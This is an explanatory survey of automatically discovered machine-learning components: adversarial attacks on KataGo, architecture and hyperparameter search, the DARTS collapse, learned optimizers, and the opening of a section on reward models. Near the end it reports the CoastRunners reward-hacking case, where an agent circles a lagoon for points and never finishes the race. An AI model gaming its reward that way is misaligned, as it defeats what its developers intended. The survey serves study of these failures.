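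In 2022 researchers trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, and then to surround the ring. KataGo misjudged the danger and lost the whole ring. The adversary won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, although it loses to human amateurs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that a later version still won at 10 million visits per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the technique and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

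Like the shortcuts found in vision networks, KataGo's method of judging groups works in ordinary games but fails outside them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each repaired program.

| Repair | Program tested | Best new attack | KataGo-style search per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | December 2023 | 65% wins | 4,096 visits |
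| Practice on ring positions and newer attacks | May 2024 | 56% wins | 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final defender | 42% wins | 65,536 visits |
| Transformer in place of convolutional network | New program | 78% wins | 65,536 visits |

KataGo's developer made the first repair by starting a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, from ring positions. The original adversary then stopped winning, but variants that used rings of other shapes succeeded. Another adversary exploited an unrelated fault and won 91% of games at 512 visits. It led KataGo to give up two stones that a rule against repeating positions then prevented it from winning back, even though one of the network's inputs marks the moves this rule forbids.

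In the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker and a defender. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the repair made KataGo harder to attack.

The third repair, a transformer, also tested a proposal by KataGo's developer that convolutional networks fail on large rings of stones because they evaluate groups from local patterns. A transformer can relate distant points directly, but this one had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program meets only opponents that share its misjudgments, though they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. They tested no programs newer than May 2024, and later versions of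 KataGo may be harder to exploit.

### Where a good score was enough

Stockfish's developers can no longer trace a misjudgment to a term such as king safety, but they can test a new network over tens of thousands of games and discard it if it loses. These results are easy to obtain and reliable, which made up for most of the lost readability. Developers had already tested changes this way when they could read the evaluation, so they lost less by switching to a network than it might seem.

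KataGo had an equally clear measure of success, but wins against ordinary opponents are weak evidence of how well it plays rare positions. If a ring turned a win into a loss in one of every 100,000 ordinary games, KataGo's rating against an equal opponent would fall by about 0.007 points. The 100,000-game Stockfish tests had margins of error of about 1 point, so a test of that size would miss the weakness. But an opponent who can steer the game towards a ring can exploit the weakness nearly every time. Fishtest has the same limitation, because it plays versions of Stockfish against each other.

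Translation developers could not use their most trustworthy measure of quality after every change, and the score that was easier to compute was not fully reliable. They still greatly reduced the faults of 2017, largely by training bigger models on far more text. Their task was easier because most users do not look for the sentences a translator handles worst. KataGo's repairs had to withstand adversaries that adapted to each one, so testing them took a lot of computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them.

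## Automated search for architectures and hyperparameters, 2012 to 2026

The networks in Stockfish and KataGo got their weights from training, but people still decided how many layers the networks had and how fast they learned. These are *hyperparameters*, settings chosen before training. A program can also choose them by training many networks with different settings and keeping the one with the best score. *Architecture search* applies the same idea to a network's structure. Engineers can read the resulting list of layers and connections but may not know the reason for each choice.

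### From grids to informed guesses

In the early 2010s most developers tuned hyperparameters by hand, by grid search, or both. A grid search tries every combination of a few values for each setting, so four values for each of seven settings require 4⁷ = 16,384 trials. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) instead drew every setting at random from a range. They tuned a small network with seven settings on eight image tasks, most involving handwritten digits. Eight random trials did at least as well as grids that averaged 100 trials.

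Random search did well because only one to four of the seven settings mattered much on any one task. If only one of two settings matters, a three-by-three grid tests just three values of it, while nine random trials test nine. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings differed between tasks, so no single small grid would have suited them all. If a share v of all combinations is good enough, the chance that T random trials find one is:

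chance of success = 1 − (1 − v)^T

When 1% of combinations are good enough, 100 trials succeed 63% of the time.

Bergstra and Bengio acknowledged that tuning by hand gives researchers some insight into how the settings affect the result. They also gained such insight from random search, by fitting a statistical model to the trials to find which settings mattered. Other researchers could repeat this procedure, whereas hand tuning is difficult to repeat.

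People had traditionally done the tuning because they are efficient when only a few trials are possible, as *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* explains. Bayesian optimization automates their habit of learning from earlier trials. A statistical model predicts the error of each untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. The program then tries the setting with the largest expected improvement:

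expected improvement = average of max(best error so far − error at this setting, 0)

Suppose the lowest error so far is 10.5%. Setting A will almost certainly give 10%, an improvement of 0.5 points. Setting B is equally likely to give 8%, an improvement of 2.5 points, or 14%, which is no improvement, so its expected improvement is 1.25 points. A program that picks the setting with the largest expected improvement tries B first. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) reported better results than experts had achieved by tuning. People still chose which hyperparameters to tune, their ranges, the score and the number of trials.

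### Searching for whole architectures

*Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, divides most methods into three parts: a search space (the set of allowed designs), a strategy for picking designs from it, and a way of estimating each design's quality. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a small network called a controller to pick the designs. For each layer, the controller chose the height, width and number of the filters, with four options each, and which earlier layers to connect to. Not counting the connections, a 15-layer network has about 10²⁷ possible designs.

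Their program trained each design on 45,000 photos from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten categories, and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. It turned that accuracy into a reward R and adjusted the controller:

update = average over designs of (R − b) × gradient of log P(design)

Here b is a running average of earlier rewards, so designs that do better than average become more likely. After 12,800 designs, the best network had a test error of 5.50%. When Zoph and Le let the controller make one more choice per layer, the error was 6.01%. They reached 3.65% after fixing the positions of two pooling layers, which shrink the image, and, once the search ended, adding 40 filters to every layer. The best human-designed network in their comparison had an error of 3.46%.

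The controller produced no explanation of its choices, but Zoph and Le could test which ones mattered by altering the finished design. When they removed its skip connections, which carry a layer's output past later layers unchanged, the error rose from 5.50% to 7.97%. When they added every possible skip connection, it rose only to 5.56%.

Later searches covered only a small block, called a cell, which people stacked in a fixed pattern. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) used a controller to train 20,000 such networks on 450 GPUs. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaced the controller with evolution. Its program kept 100 trained networks. It repeatedly drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate, changed one operation or connection in the copy, trained it, and discarded the oldest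 of the 100. Discarding the oldest instead of the worst stopped the search from concentrating on networks that scored well early. The resulting network, AmoebaNet-A, was the first evolved image classifier to surpass hand-made designs.

Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, avoided training thousands of networks. They trained one large network in which every connection mixes all the candidate operations:

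output = sum over operations of p_o × o(x), where p_o = exp(α_o) / (sum of exp(α) over all operations)

With three operations and α values of 1, 0 and 0, the mix is 58%, 21% and 21%. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights on the training photos and adjusting the α values on the validation photos. At the end, the program keeps only the operations with the largest α values, and developers use the resulting cell in a larger network, which they train from scratch. DARTS reached a test error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.55% for the best evolved network, with about a thousandth of the computation.

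| Method | What people let the search vary | Score | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, 2012 | Seven settings, each within a range | Validation accuracy | Up to 256 trials per task |
| Reinforcement learning, 2016 | Filters and connections in each layer | Validation accuracy, cubed | 12,800 networks, 800 GPUs at once |
| Evolution, 2018 | Contents of two kinds of cell | Validation accuracy | 20,000 networks, 450 GPUs for about 7 days |
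| DARTS, 2018 | Contents of two kinds of cell, from eight operations | Validation loss | 4 days on one GPU |

### Random designs as a baseline

Liu and colleagues noticed that random search was competitive in their own tests. The best of 24 random designs had an error of 3.29%, which they took as a sign of how much the search space matters. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) used a stronger version that stops training weak candidates early. It reached an error of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. DARTS still did better than this stronger random search, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

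Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent conference papers that introduced search methods and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly. Even the teams that released their search code left out the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. An engineer therefore can't rerun a search exactly to find out why it produced a particular design.

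Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods with random designs from the same search spaces, using the same training recipe for both:

relative improvement = 100 × (accuracy of searched designs − accuracy of random designs) / accuracy of random designs

Across five image datasets, designs found by automated search did worse than the average for randomly chosen designs in 13 of 40 comparisons. Only one search method, P-DARTS, beat that average on all five datasets. The largest gain over the average on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points. Switching from the simplest training recipe to the most elaborate one raised the accuracy of random designs by over 3 points.

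Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS search space, and all reached between 96.18% and 97.56% accuracy. When they replaced the candidate operations with deliberately poor ones, accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. The hand-designed overall network structure was so good that the operations a search chose for the cells hardly mattered. Retraining 32 designs with a different random seed changed their accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to change the ranking of many of them.

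This is strong evidence against the early claims for cell-based search on small photos, but weaker evidence about search in general. Yang and colleagues tested only methods that need fairly little compute, and a search can't find a much better design if its search space doesn't contain one. Real and colleagues used far more compute and found that evolution and reinforcement learning both beat random search.

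### The DARTS collapse

DARTS also produced worse designs the longer it ran. After a certain number of passes through the data, its cells filled up with skip connections. A skip connection has no weights to train, so a network made mostly of them can learn little.

Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, reproduced the fault in small search spaces. In one, each connection could be a convolution or a skip connection, and DARTS chose mostly skip connections. In another, the options were a convolution or random noise, and DARTS chose noise for five of eight operations. They also built a space of only 81 designs and trained every one beforehand to find the best. DARTS came close to the best design, then moved away from it after about 40 passes through the data. The validation error of the large search network levelled off instead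 of rising, so it could not be used to detect the problem.

Zela and colleagues suspected the last step, when DARTS replaces each mix of operations with a single one. This moves the α values some distance d from the point the search had reached. If that point is a minimum of the validation loss, the loss rises by roughly:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × λ × d²

The curvature λ measures how steeply the loss rises around the minimum. At a given distance from the minimum, ten times the curvature means ten times the increase in loss. The researchers measured the curvature in the steepest direction for 24 designs from one search space, and it correlated strongly with test error (0.867, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

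The simplest proposed repair stops the search when the curvature has grown by more than a third within five passes, and returns the design from five passes earlier. It lowered the average test error in all 12 combinations of search space and image dataset, in one case from 4.66% to 3.05%.

The other repair was regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Zela and colleagues either penalized large weights more heavily or distorted the training images. In a test on estimating depth from pairs of images, they increased the distortion from none to the strongest level. The search network's validation error fell from 4.49 to 3.28 and then rose to 7.45, while the test error of the final design fell steadily from 3.83 to 2.33. A developer who picked the design with the lowest validation error during the search would have ended up with a test error of 3.37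 and missed the best design, which had the highest validation error.

The regularized version met the definition of repair used here on most of the tests. On CIFAR-100, it cut the error from 20.58% to 18.01%. On CIFAR-10, where DARTS already worked well, the error rose from 2.91% to 2.95%, a change smaller than the variation between runs.

### Four explanations for one fault

Researchers disagreed about the cause even after these repairs worked. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *DARTS+*, blamed overfitting. In their runs, the large network reached 99% accuracy on its training photos but only 88% on the validation photos of CIFAR-10 and 60% on those of CIFAR-100. They argued that the later cells then do better by taking features directly from the earlier ones through skip connections. They proposed stopping the search as soon as a cell contains two skip connections. The survey *Efficient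 Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023) lists several more repairs, including randomly switching off skip connections early in the search.

*DARTS-* (2020) gives a counterexample to the curvature explanation. The method adds an extra skip connection that does not compete with the other operations. Curvature still grew during the search, but of five designs sampled along the way, the one with the highest curvature performed best. Curvature can therefore be a useful warning sign in ordinary DARTS without causing bad designs.

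Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, argued that the large α values for skip connections were reasonable and that the mistake was to read α as a measure of importance. The input to a late connection has already been processed by earlier convolutions, so it is often closer to the desired result than the output of one more convolution. As the large network improves, the gap between the α values for skip connections and convolutions therefore grows.

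Wang and colleagues tested whether the operation with the larger α was the better one, in a search space where each connection was either a convolution or a skip connection. Skip connections had the larger α on 12 of 14 connections, but the network did better with the convolution on half of the connections. They then changed only how they selected operations after the search. Their program removes each operation in turn and keeps the one whose removal hurts accuracy most. This reduced test error on CIFAR-10 from 3.00% to 2.61%.

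The selection experiment is the best evidence about the cause because it changed only the selection rule. It fits part of what Zela and colleagues proposed, since both explanations place much of the damage in the step from a mix of operations to a single one. Liu and colleagues had named that step as a possible weakness in the original DARTS paper, before other teams reported the collapse, but they did not mention skip connections. Working repairs appeared about 15 months after DARTS, nearly two years before the selection experiment provided this evidence about the cause.

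### Rules that people can read again

Some researchers used large numbers of trained networks to find general rules instead of a single winner. For *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), they sampled many networks and looked for patterns in the best ones. A network's width is the number of values it computes at each position in the image, and in the best networks it grew roughly in a straight line:

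width of block j = w₀ + w_a × j

If the first block has a width of 48 and each later block adds 24, the widths are 48, 72, 96 and so on. The designer then rounds them so that neighbouring blocks share a width. The resulting design family, RegNet, has six adjustable numbers. Engineers can use the rule to predict which designs are worth training, although it doesn't explain why linear growth in width works.

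Methods for augmenting training photos were first designed by hand, then learned, and later mostly designed by hand again. In *AutoAugment* (2018), Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues searched for a policy made of pairs of operations, such as rotating or shearing a photo, each with its own probability and strength. The policy cut the best error on CIFAR-10 by 0.6 percentage points, to 1.5%. According to *Population Based Augmentation* (2019), the search had to train thousands of models, and the final policy had 25 pairs, which amounts to 50 operations and 100 numbers. The most elaborate training recipe that Yang and colleagues tested also included AutoAugment, so some of the gain they credited to training came from a search.

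*RandAugment* (2019) replaced the policy with two numbers, which set how many operations to apply to each photo and how strongly to apply them. The program picks the operations at random from a list that people wrote. RandAugment matched or beat all earlier automated methods on the standard benchmarks. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) explains that a simple grid search is enough because there are only two numbers to set.

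Most of the detail in the learned policy was apparently unnecessary, and removing it made the search space small enough for developers to tune RandAugment directly on the real task. To save money, earlier methods searched with small models on small datasets and made the risky assumption that the best policy would suit large ones too. Researchers can also vary RandAugment's strength to study how much augmentation models of different sizes need, which would be hard to do with 100 separate numbers.

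### Architectures proposed by language models

By 2024 researchers had begun to use language models to propose architectures. When the model writes a design as code, the search no longer needs a fixed list of operations. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, a system in which some agents propose an architecture and others criticize it, after which the system writes the code and trains the network. Genesys tests promising designs at increasing sizes, from 14 million weights to as many as 350 million, with fewer trials at each larger size. The system produced 1,162 new designs, and the best beat known architectures such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine benchmarks.

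In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) concentrated on linear attention, a less compute-intensive version of the mechanism that transformers use to relate words to one another. Their system, ASI-Arch, ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 architectures that the team rates as state of the art. The best one's improvement over DeltaNet, an earlier design, was nearly three times Mamba2's.

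The highest score among many designs overstates the winning design's quality. If 1,000 equally good designs were scored with some random error, the highest score would on average be about 3.2 standard deviations too high. Genesys reduces this problem by retesting designs at larger sizes, up to 350 million weights. That is still small for a language model, so developers who adopt a winning design have to assume, as the users of AutoAugment did, that a result from small models holds for large ones.

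A written proposal can include a reason for a design, which a controller or an evolutionary search cannot provide. The reason is only a hypothesis until someone removes the feature and measures the effect. For example, researchers gave several plausible reasons for the DARTS collapse, and at least one did not hold in general. The proposals may also be more familiar to engineers than the number of designs suggests, since the agents in *When AI Designs AI* mostly rearranged human ideas. Research on such agents continued in 2026 with *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* and *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, a case study of one agent's behavior.

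### Robustness, debugging and current models

The comparisons by Li and Talwalkar and by Yang and colleagues measured accuracy and computation, so they don't show whether searched networks are easier to fool or harder to interpret. The shape and texture tests by Burgert and colleagues provide a little evidence, because they included the basic version of EfficientNet, which came from an architecture search. When local shape was disrupted, EfficientNet did about as badly as the hand-designed ResNet-50 with basic training, while ResNet-50 with modern training did much better. On this one test, the training recipe mattered far more than whether the network was designed by hand or by search.

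The teams that studied the DARTS collapse measured the effect of their fixes well, reporting errors before and after on several datasets. They did not list the failures they expected in advance, or record how long engineers took to find the fault. All of them were researchers who knew the method closely, so their results don't show how an ordinary developer would cope when an automated tool returns a bad design. The collapse was at least easy to see, because a cell full of skip connections looks wrong on a diagram.

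Most large language models with published designs are transformers, an architecture that Google researchers designed by hand in 2017. The vision model DINOv3 also has a hand-designed architecture. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full architectures of their strongest models, so outsiders can't tell how much of those designs came from automated search.

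## Optimizers and learning rules found by machine, 2016 to 2026

Besides searching for network architectures, researchers have used machines to find the *update rule*, which turns each batch of training examples into changes to a network's weights. Some searches produce another network whose weights encode the rule, and others produce a short program. Comparing the two helps separate the effect of a rule's form from the effect of having a machine find it.

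### From gradient descent to Adam

The simplest update rule is gradient descent. A weight's gradient g measures how fast the training error would rise if the weight increased slightly, so the rule moves the weight the other way:

new weight = weight − learning rate × g

Momentum replaces g with a running total of past gradients, which smooths out random variation between batches:

velocity = β × old velocity + g

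With a β of 0.9, a gradient still counts about 35% as much ten steps later. Adam, a later hand-designed rule, also divides by the typical size of recent gradients. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, write out AdamW, the version that trained DINOv3. Without two small corrections, it is:

m = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × g

v = 0.999 × old v + 0.001 × g²

new weight = weight − learning rate × (m / √v + λ × weight)

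The last term, weight decay, pulls weights towards zero. If a weight's gradient is always 0.01, both m and √v settle at 0.01, and the first term is 1. The first term is also 1 if the gradient is always 100, so Adam takes steps of similar size for weights with very different gradients. Developers can follow this arithmetic but still find a good learning rate by trial and error.

### VeLO and the limits of its training range

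In 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues revived the idea of replacing the hand-designed update formula with a small network that takes in gradients and outputs weight changes. Training such a learned optimizer requires two loops. In the inner loop, the optimizer trains an ordinary network. In the outer loop, another procedure scores the result and adjusts the optimizer's weights to improve the score.

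Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, did this on a much larger scale. A tiny network, with four units in each hidden layer, computes the change to each weight of the model being trained. A larger network sets the tiny network's weights, using information such as the current training error and how much of the training run is left. They trained VeLO on a wide variety of generated tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is a Google AI chip), and scored it on the error at the end of each task's training run.

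On 83 small test tasks, VeLO, with no tuning, trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent evaluation, questioned whether VeLO justified the computation used to train it and pointed out that users must tell VeLO in advance how many steps a run will take.

Metz and colleagues also reported where VeLO failed:

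| Outside the training range | Result |
|---|---|
| Models with more than about 500 million weights | Fell behind hand-designed rules; unstable on a language model with 8 billion weights |
| Runs of 200,000 steps or more | On a materials-science network, did worse than in shorter runs |
| Continuing a finished run | Error often jumped or slowly grew |
| Reinforcement learning | With one training method, a simulated four-legged robot only learned to stand still |

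Developers could have suspected each of these problems from the list of training tasks, which included no reinforcement learning and few models with even 25 million weights. But the list did not reliably predict which unfamiliar tasks VeLO would fail on, because it did well on object detection and 3D scene reconstruction, neither of which was in its training.

The team found that many runs in which VeLO trained a language model with 100 million weights broke down because values inside the model grew without limit, until the computer's arithmetic lost precision. Adding slight weight decay, as in AdamW, made training stable, but it gave users a setting to tune again, and the 8-billion-weight model was unstable even with it. The diagnosis also did not explain which part of VeLO let the values grow.

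### Taking learned optimizers apart

Two years before VeLO, *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020) studied how smaller learned optimizers work internally. The researchers trained one optimizer for each of four simple tasks, the largest of which was to train a network with 82,250 weights to read handwritten digits. Each optimizer received only the gradient and kept a memory of earlier steps. All four beat momentum, Adam and a related rule on the training score, even though the researchers had tuned those rules for each task.

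The researchers first held an optimizer's memory fixed and plotted the change it made to a weight against the gradient. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens its ends. The learned optimizers' plots showed both the shift and the flattened ends.

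The team then looked for states in which the memory stops changing as long as the gradient stays the same. Near such a state, a complicated network behaves almost like a linear system, which they could rewrite as a set of momentum rules:

v_j = β_j × old v_j + α_j × g + constant

Each β_j sets how long one component of the memory lasts, and α_j is that component's learning rate. In some optimizers the main β matched the best hand-tuned momentum setting, and those optimizers performed just like momentum.

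On two tasks the optimizers had also learned a schedule that changed the learning rate over time even without gradients. They also lowered the learning rate after large gradients, as some hand-designed rules do, but by a new mechanism. The optimizer for digit recognition used different learning rates for different layers. Maheswaranathan and colleagues warned that this last finding was only a correlation, since the optimizer might have been responding to something else that differed between layers.

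The researchers wrote that they still lacked "a holistic picture" of how these mechanisms work together. They hoped such work would eventually let developers predict which new problems a learned optimizer can handle. VeLO is harder to explain because its structure is more complex and it covers many more tasks. Metz and colleagues found that its step sizes increased rapidly and then decreased gradually, a pattern nobody had programmed, but they left reverse-engineering its techniques as an open question.

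### Lion, an optimizer found as code

Other researchers searched for programs. AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues published in 2020, searched for whole learning algorithms built from mathematical operations, but tested them only on toy tasks. Chen and colleagues, who included Real, searched only for optimizers and aimed to train large models with them.

Their search started with 1,000 copies of AdamW. It repeatedly copied a good program and inserted, deleted or changed one statement. To save time, it scored each program by using it to train a small model, which took at most 20 minutes. In many searches, later programs eventually did better on the small model but worse on a larger one. The team therefore tested promising programs on tasks about 10 and then 100 times as large, and kept only those that still beat the baseline.

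The raw winning program had 21 statements. Software removed nine that had no effect on the output, and Chen and colleagues simplified the remaining 12 to six. They deleted two operations after checking that quality did not drop, and recognized that squaring a number, taking the root and dividing by the result gives the number's sign. They also merged two averaging steps. With rounded constants, the program computed:

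1.1 × (0.9 × old m + 0.1 × g) − 0.1 × g = 0.99 × old m + 0.01 × g

The team named the result Lion:

c = 0.9 × old m + 0.1 × g

new weight = weight − learning rate × (sign(c) + λ × weight)

m = 0.99 × old m + 0.01 × g

The sign is +1 or −1, so apart from weight decay, every weight moves by the full learning rate at every step. Adam takes smaller steps when gradients are inconsistent from step to step. The table compares the two methods' steps for three gradient patterns, before multiplying by the learning rate and without weight decay.

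| Recent gradients | Size of Adam's step | Size of Lion's step |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Three of every four are 1, the fourth is −1 | About 0.5 | 1 |
| Random, averaging zero | Typically about 0.23 | 1 |

Lion therefore needs a smaller learning rate. In three examples from Chen and colleagues, Lion's rate was a tenth of the rate for AdamW or a similar rule. The update also multiplies the weight decay coefficient λ by the learning rate, so they raised λ tenfold to keep its effect the same. An engineer can work out both adjustments, at least roughly, from the formula.

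Lion raised one vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 77.4%, and needed less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two. By 2023 Google was using it to train the model that predicts clicks on search ads. However, a language model with 7.5 billion weights predicted text no better when trained with Lion than with a hand-designed rule. Lion's advantage also shrank when developers used strong data augmentation or small batches. The team found these limits by experiment, since they aren't apparent from the formula.

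Chen and colleagues could also test individual lines. When they used the same averaging constant in both places, a smaller transformer's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.2%, below the 78.9% it reached with AdamW. Their explanation for Lion's success is less certain. They suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which acts as regularization. In support, they report that a transformer trained with Lion had a higher training error than one trained with AdamW but was more accurate on new photos.

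### A reinforcement learning rule in *Nature*

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives rewards. Its update rule must determine which actions led to a reward, often using predictions of future rewards. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) used a machine to discover both what to predict and how to learn from the predictions. The resulting rule used a learned alternative to the usual reward predictions and worked on Atari video games, although the researchers had trained it only on toy problems.

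A stronger version appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Its project page, *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), describes a network that takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. Some of the predictions have no meaning assigned in advance. Many agents use the same network to learn in different games, and the outer loop adjusts the network so that they learn better. One version, Disco103, was trained on Atari games and two other collections, and did well on unfamiliar games such as NetHack. According to *GREMLIN* (2026), which applies the same procedure with smaller agents and less training, discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores.

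The 2025 team found that some of the new predictions signal upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's future actions will be. This shows what information the rule uses, but not why it makes a particular update. The team made the whole process deterministic and released Disco103's weights, so engineers can rerun a failure exactly, which they could not do with many early architecture searches.

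Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested Disco103 in a setting it was not trained for, where an agent works with a partner that is also learning. In a short navigation task, the pair's score rose by 1.066. But when the researchers paired the trained agent with the original, untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.119 lower than at the start. The partner's progress and the pair's adjustment to each other had hidden a decline in the agent's own skill.

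MAPPO, a hand-designed rule, had a different weakness. In a cooking game, agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.49 with their usual partners but only 2.99 with unfamiliar ones, while Disco103's agents scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. Luo and Li attribute Disco103's trouble partly to its failure to account for how its own learning changes the partner. Standard hand-designed rules don't account for this either, so the problem is not unique to learned rules.

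One possible fix was to let the partner learn in a separate copy of the environment. In longer navigation runs, this raised the share of tasks that Disco103's agents completed with unfamiliar partners from 46% to 56%. But in a task where agents shield each other from the wind, the same change lowered the learning score from about 0.3 to between −0.17 and −0.49, depending on how strongly the agents affected each other.

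### AlphaEvolve and agents that write algorithms

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to propose changes to code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) combines Gemini models with automatic scoring. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains the steps. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and a scorer. The language model proposes changes, the system runs and scores the new programs, and the best correct ones become starting points for further changes. The search that found Lion made random edits, whereas a language model can draw on existing knowledge of algorithms.

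*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers have applied AlphaEvolve to data-centre scheduling and to the matrix multiplications that neural networks rely on. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to find learning rules for games such as poker. The team developed the rules on four small games, then tested them unchanged on larger ones. Because the rules were code, the team could remove parts of one, VAD-CFR, and measure the effect.

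Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026 (Mitchell, *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*, 2026). Customers still have to define what counts as a good program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that mathematical experts spent many months learning to state problems so that AlphaEvolve would find valid solutions.

Other systems also produce results that people can read. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes an agent that switched a live recommendation model from Adagrad to RMSprop, both hand-designed optimizers, and improved results for real users. In *OPTScientist* (2026), agents write new optimizers in a restricted programming language, so that a compiler can reject many invalid ones before training. The best optimizer they found, RS-MR, outperformed strong baselines at training transformers.

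### Weights, code and who produced them

Lion and VeLO both came from automated searches at Google, but engineers can explain far more of Lion. They can trace or remove each step and calculate how a change in one setting should affect another. Lion also resembles signSGD, an earlier hand-designed rule based on the same sign operation, and is about as easy to read. How easily engineers can trace what a rule does therefore seems to depend more on its form than on whether a person or a machine produced it.

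The comparison is not controlled, because Lion is also much simpler than VeLO. A program with thousands of lines could be harder to diagnose than a small network, and even Lion's 21 raw statements needed cleaning up. A better test would express the same rule as both a program and a network. Metz and colleagues mention that in 2022 Zheng and colleagues trained a network as an optimizer and then converted it into a formula. Researchers could plant the same fault in both versions of such a rule and time how long engineers take to find it in each.

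Another advantage of code is that formal verification can prove a program meets a precise specification. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) combine this method with teams of agents in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*. A proof could likewise show that an optimizer carries out its formula correctly, but not that the formula will train future models well. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, praises Lion as readable and easier to analyse, but warns that rules found on small models need careful testing on large ones.

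## Reward models learned from human judgments, 2017 to 2026

In reinforcement learning, an optimizer adjusts a model's weights to increase a score called the reward. Developers long wrote the reward by hand or took it from a game. From 2017 they increasingly used a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgments to score outputs. Researchers have measured one failure of reward models unusually well, and since 2025 developers have returned to written rewards for part of training.

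### The boat that never finished

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. OpenAI assumed the points would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and added the game to an internal racing benchmark (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). The trained program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

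DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps toward a goal. A shaping reward can change the best strategy unless it is "potential-based", meaning that each position has a value and the agent earns only the change in value. If the value is the distance covered along the course and later rewards are not discounted, a boat that circles back to its starting point loses as much reward as it gains.

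The scoring rule was readable, and anyone who watched the boat could see the problem. But OpenAI did not foresee the loop, because the loop depended on where the targets were and how quickly they reappeared.

OpenAI suggested human feedback as one remedy. It also warned that a reward inferred from similar games with the help of neural networks could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal. That warning applies to any learned reward. OpenAI published it six months before its first results with reward models, so it counts as anticipation under the definition used here.

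### People's choices in place of a formula

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents without showing them the true reward. Three processes ran side by side. The agent acted and learned to earn more reward from the reward model. People watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model trained on all the choices so far. It gave each clip a score r, which implies a probability that people prefer clip A to clip B:

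P(A preferred) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

loss = −log P(the clip the person chose)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Elo scale in chess, people should choose A 73% of the time if A scores one point more than B. The loss is 0.31 if a person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss. The team also assumed that 10% of choices were random, since people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

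| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Improved on most, matched or beat the true reward on some |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | Flipped repeatedly and landed upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Succeeded |
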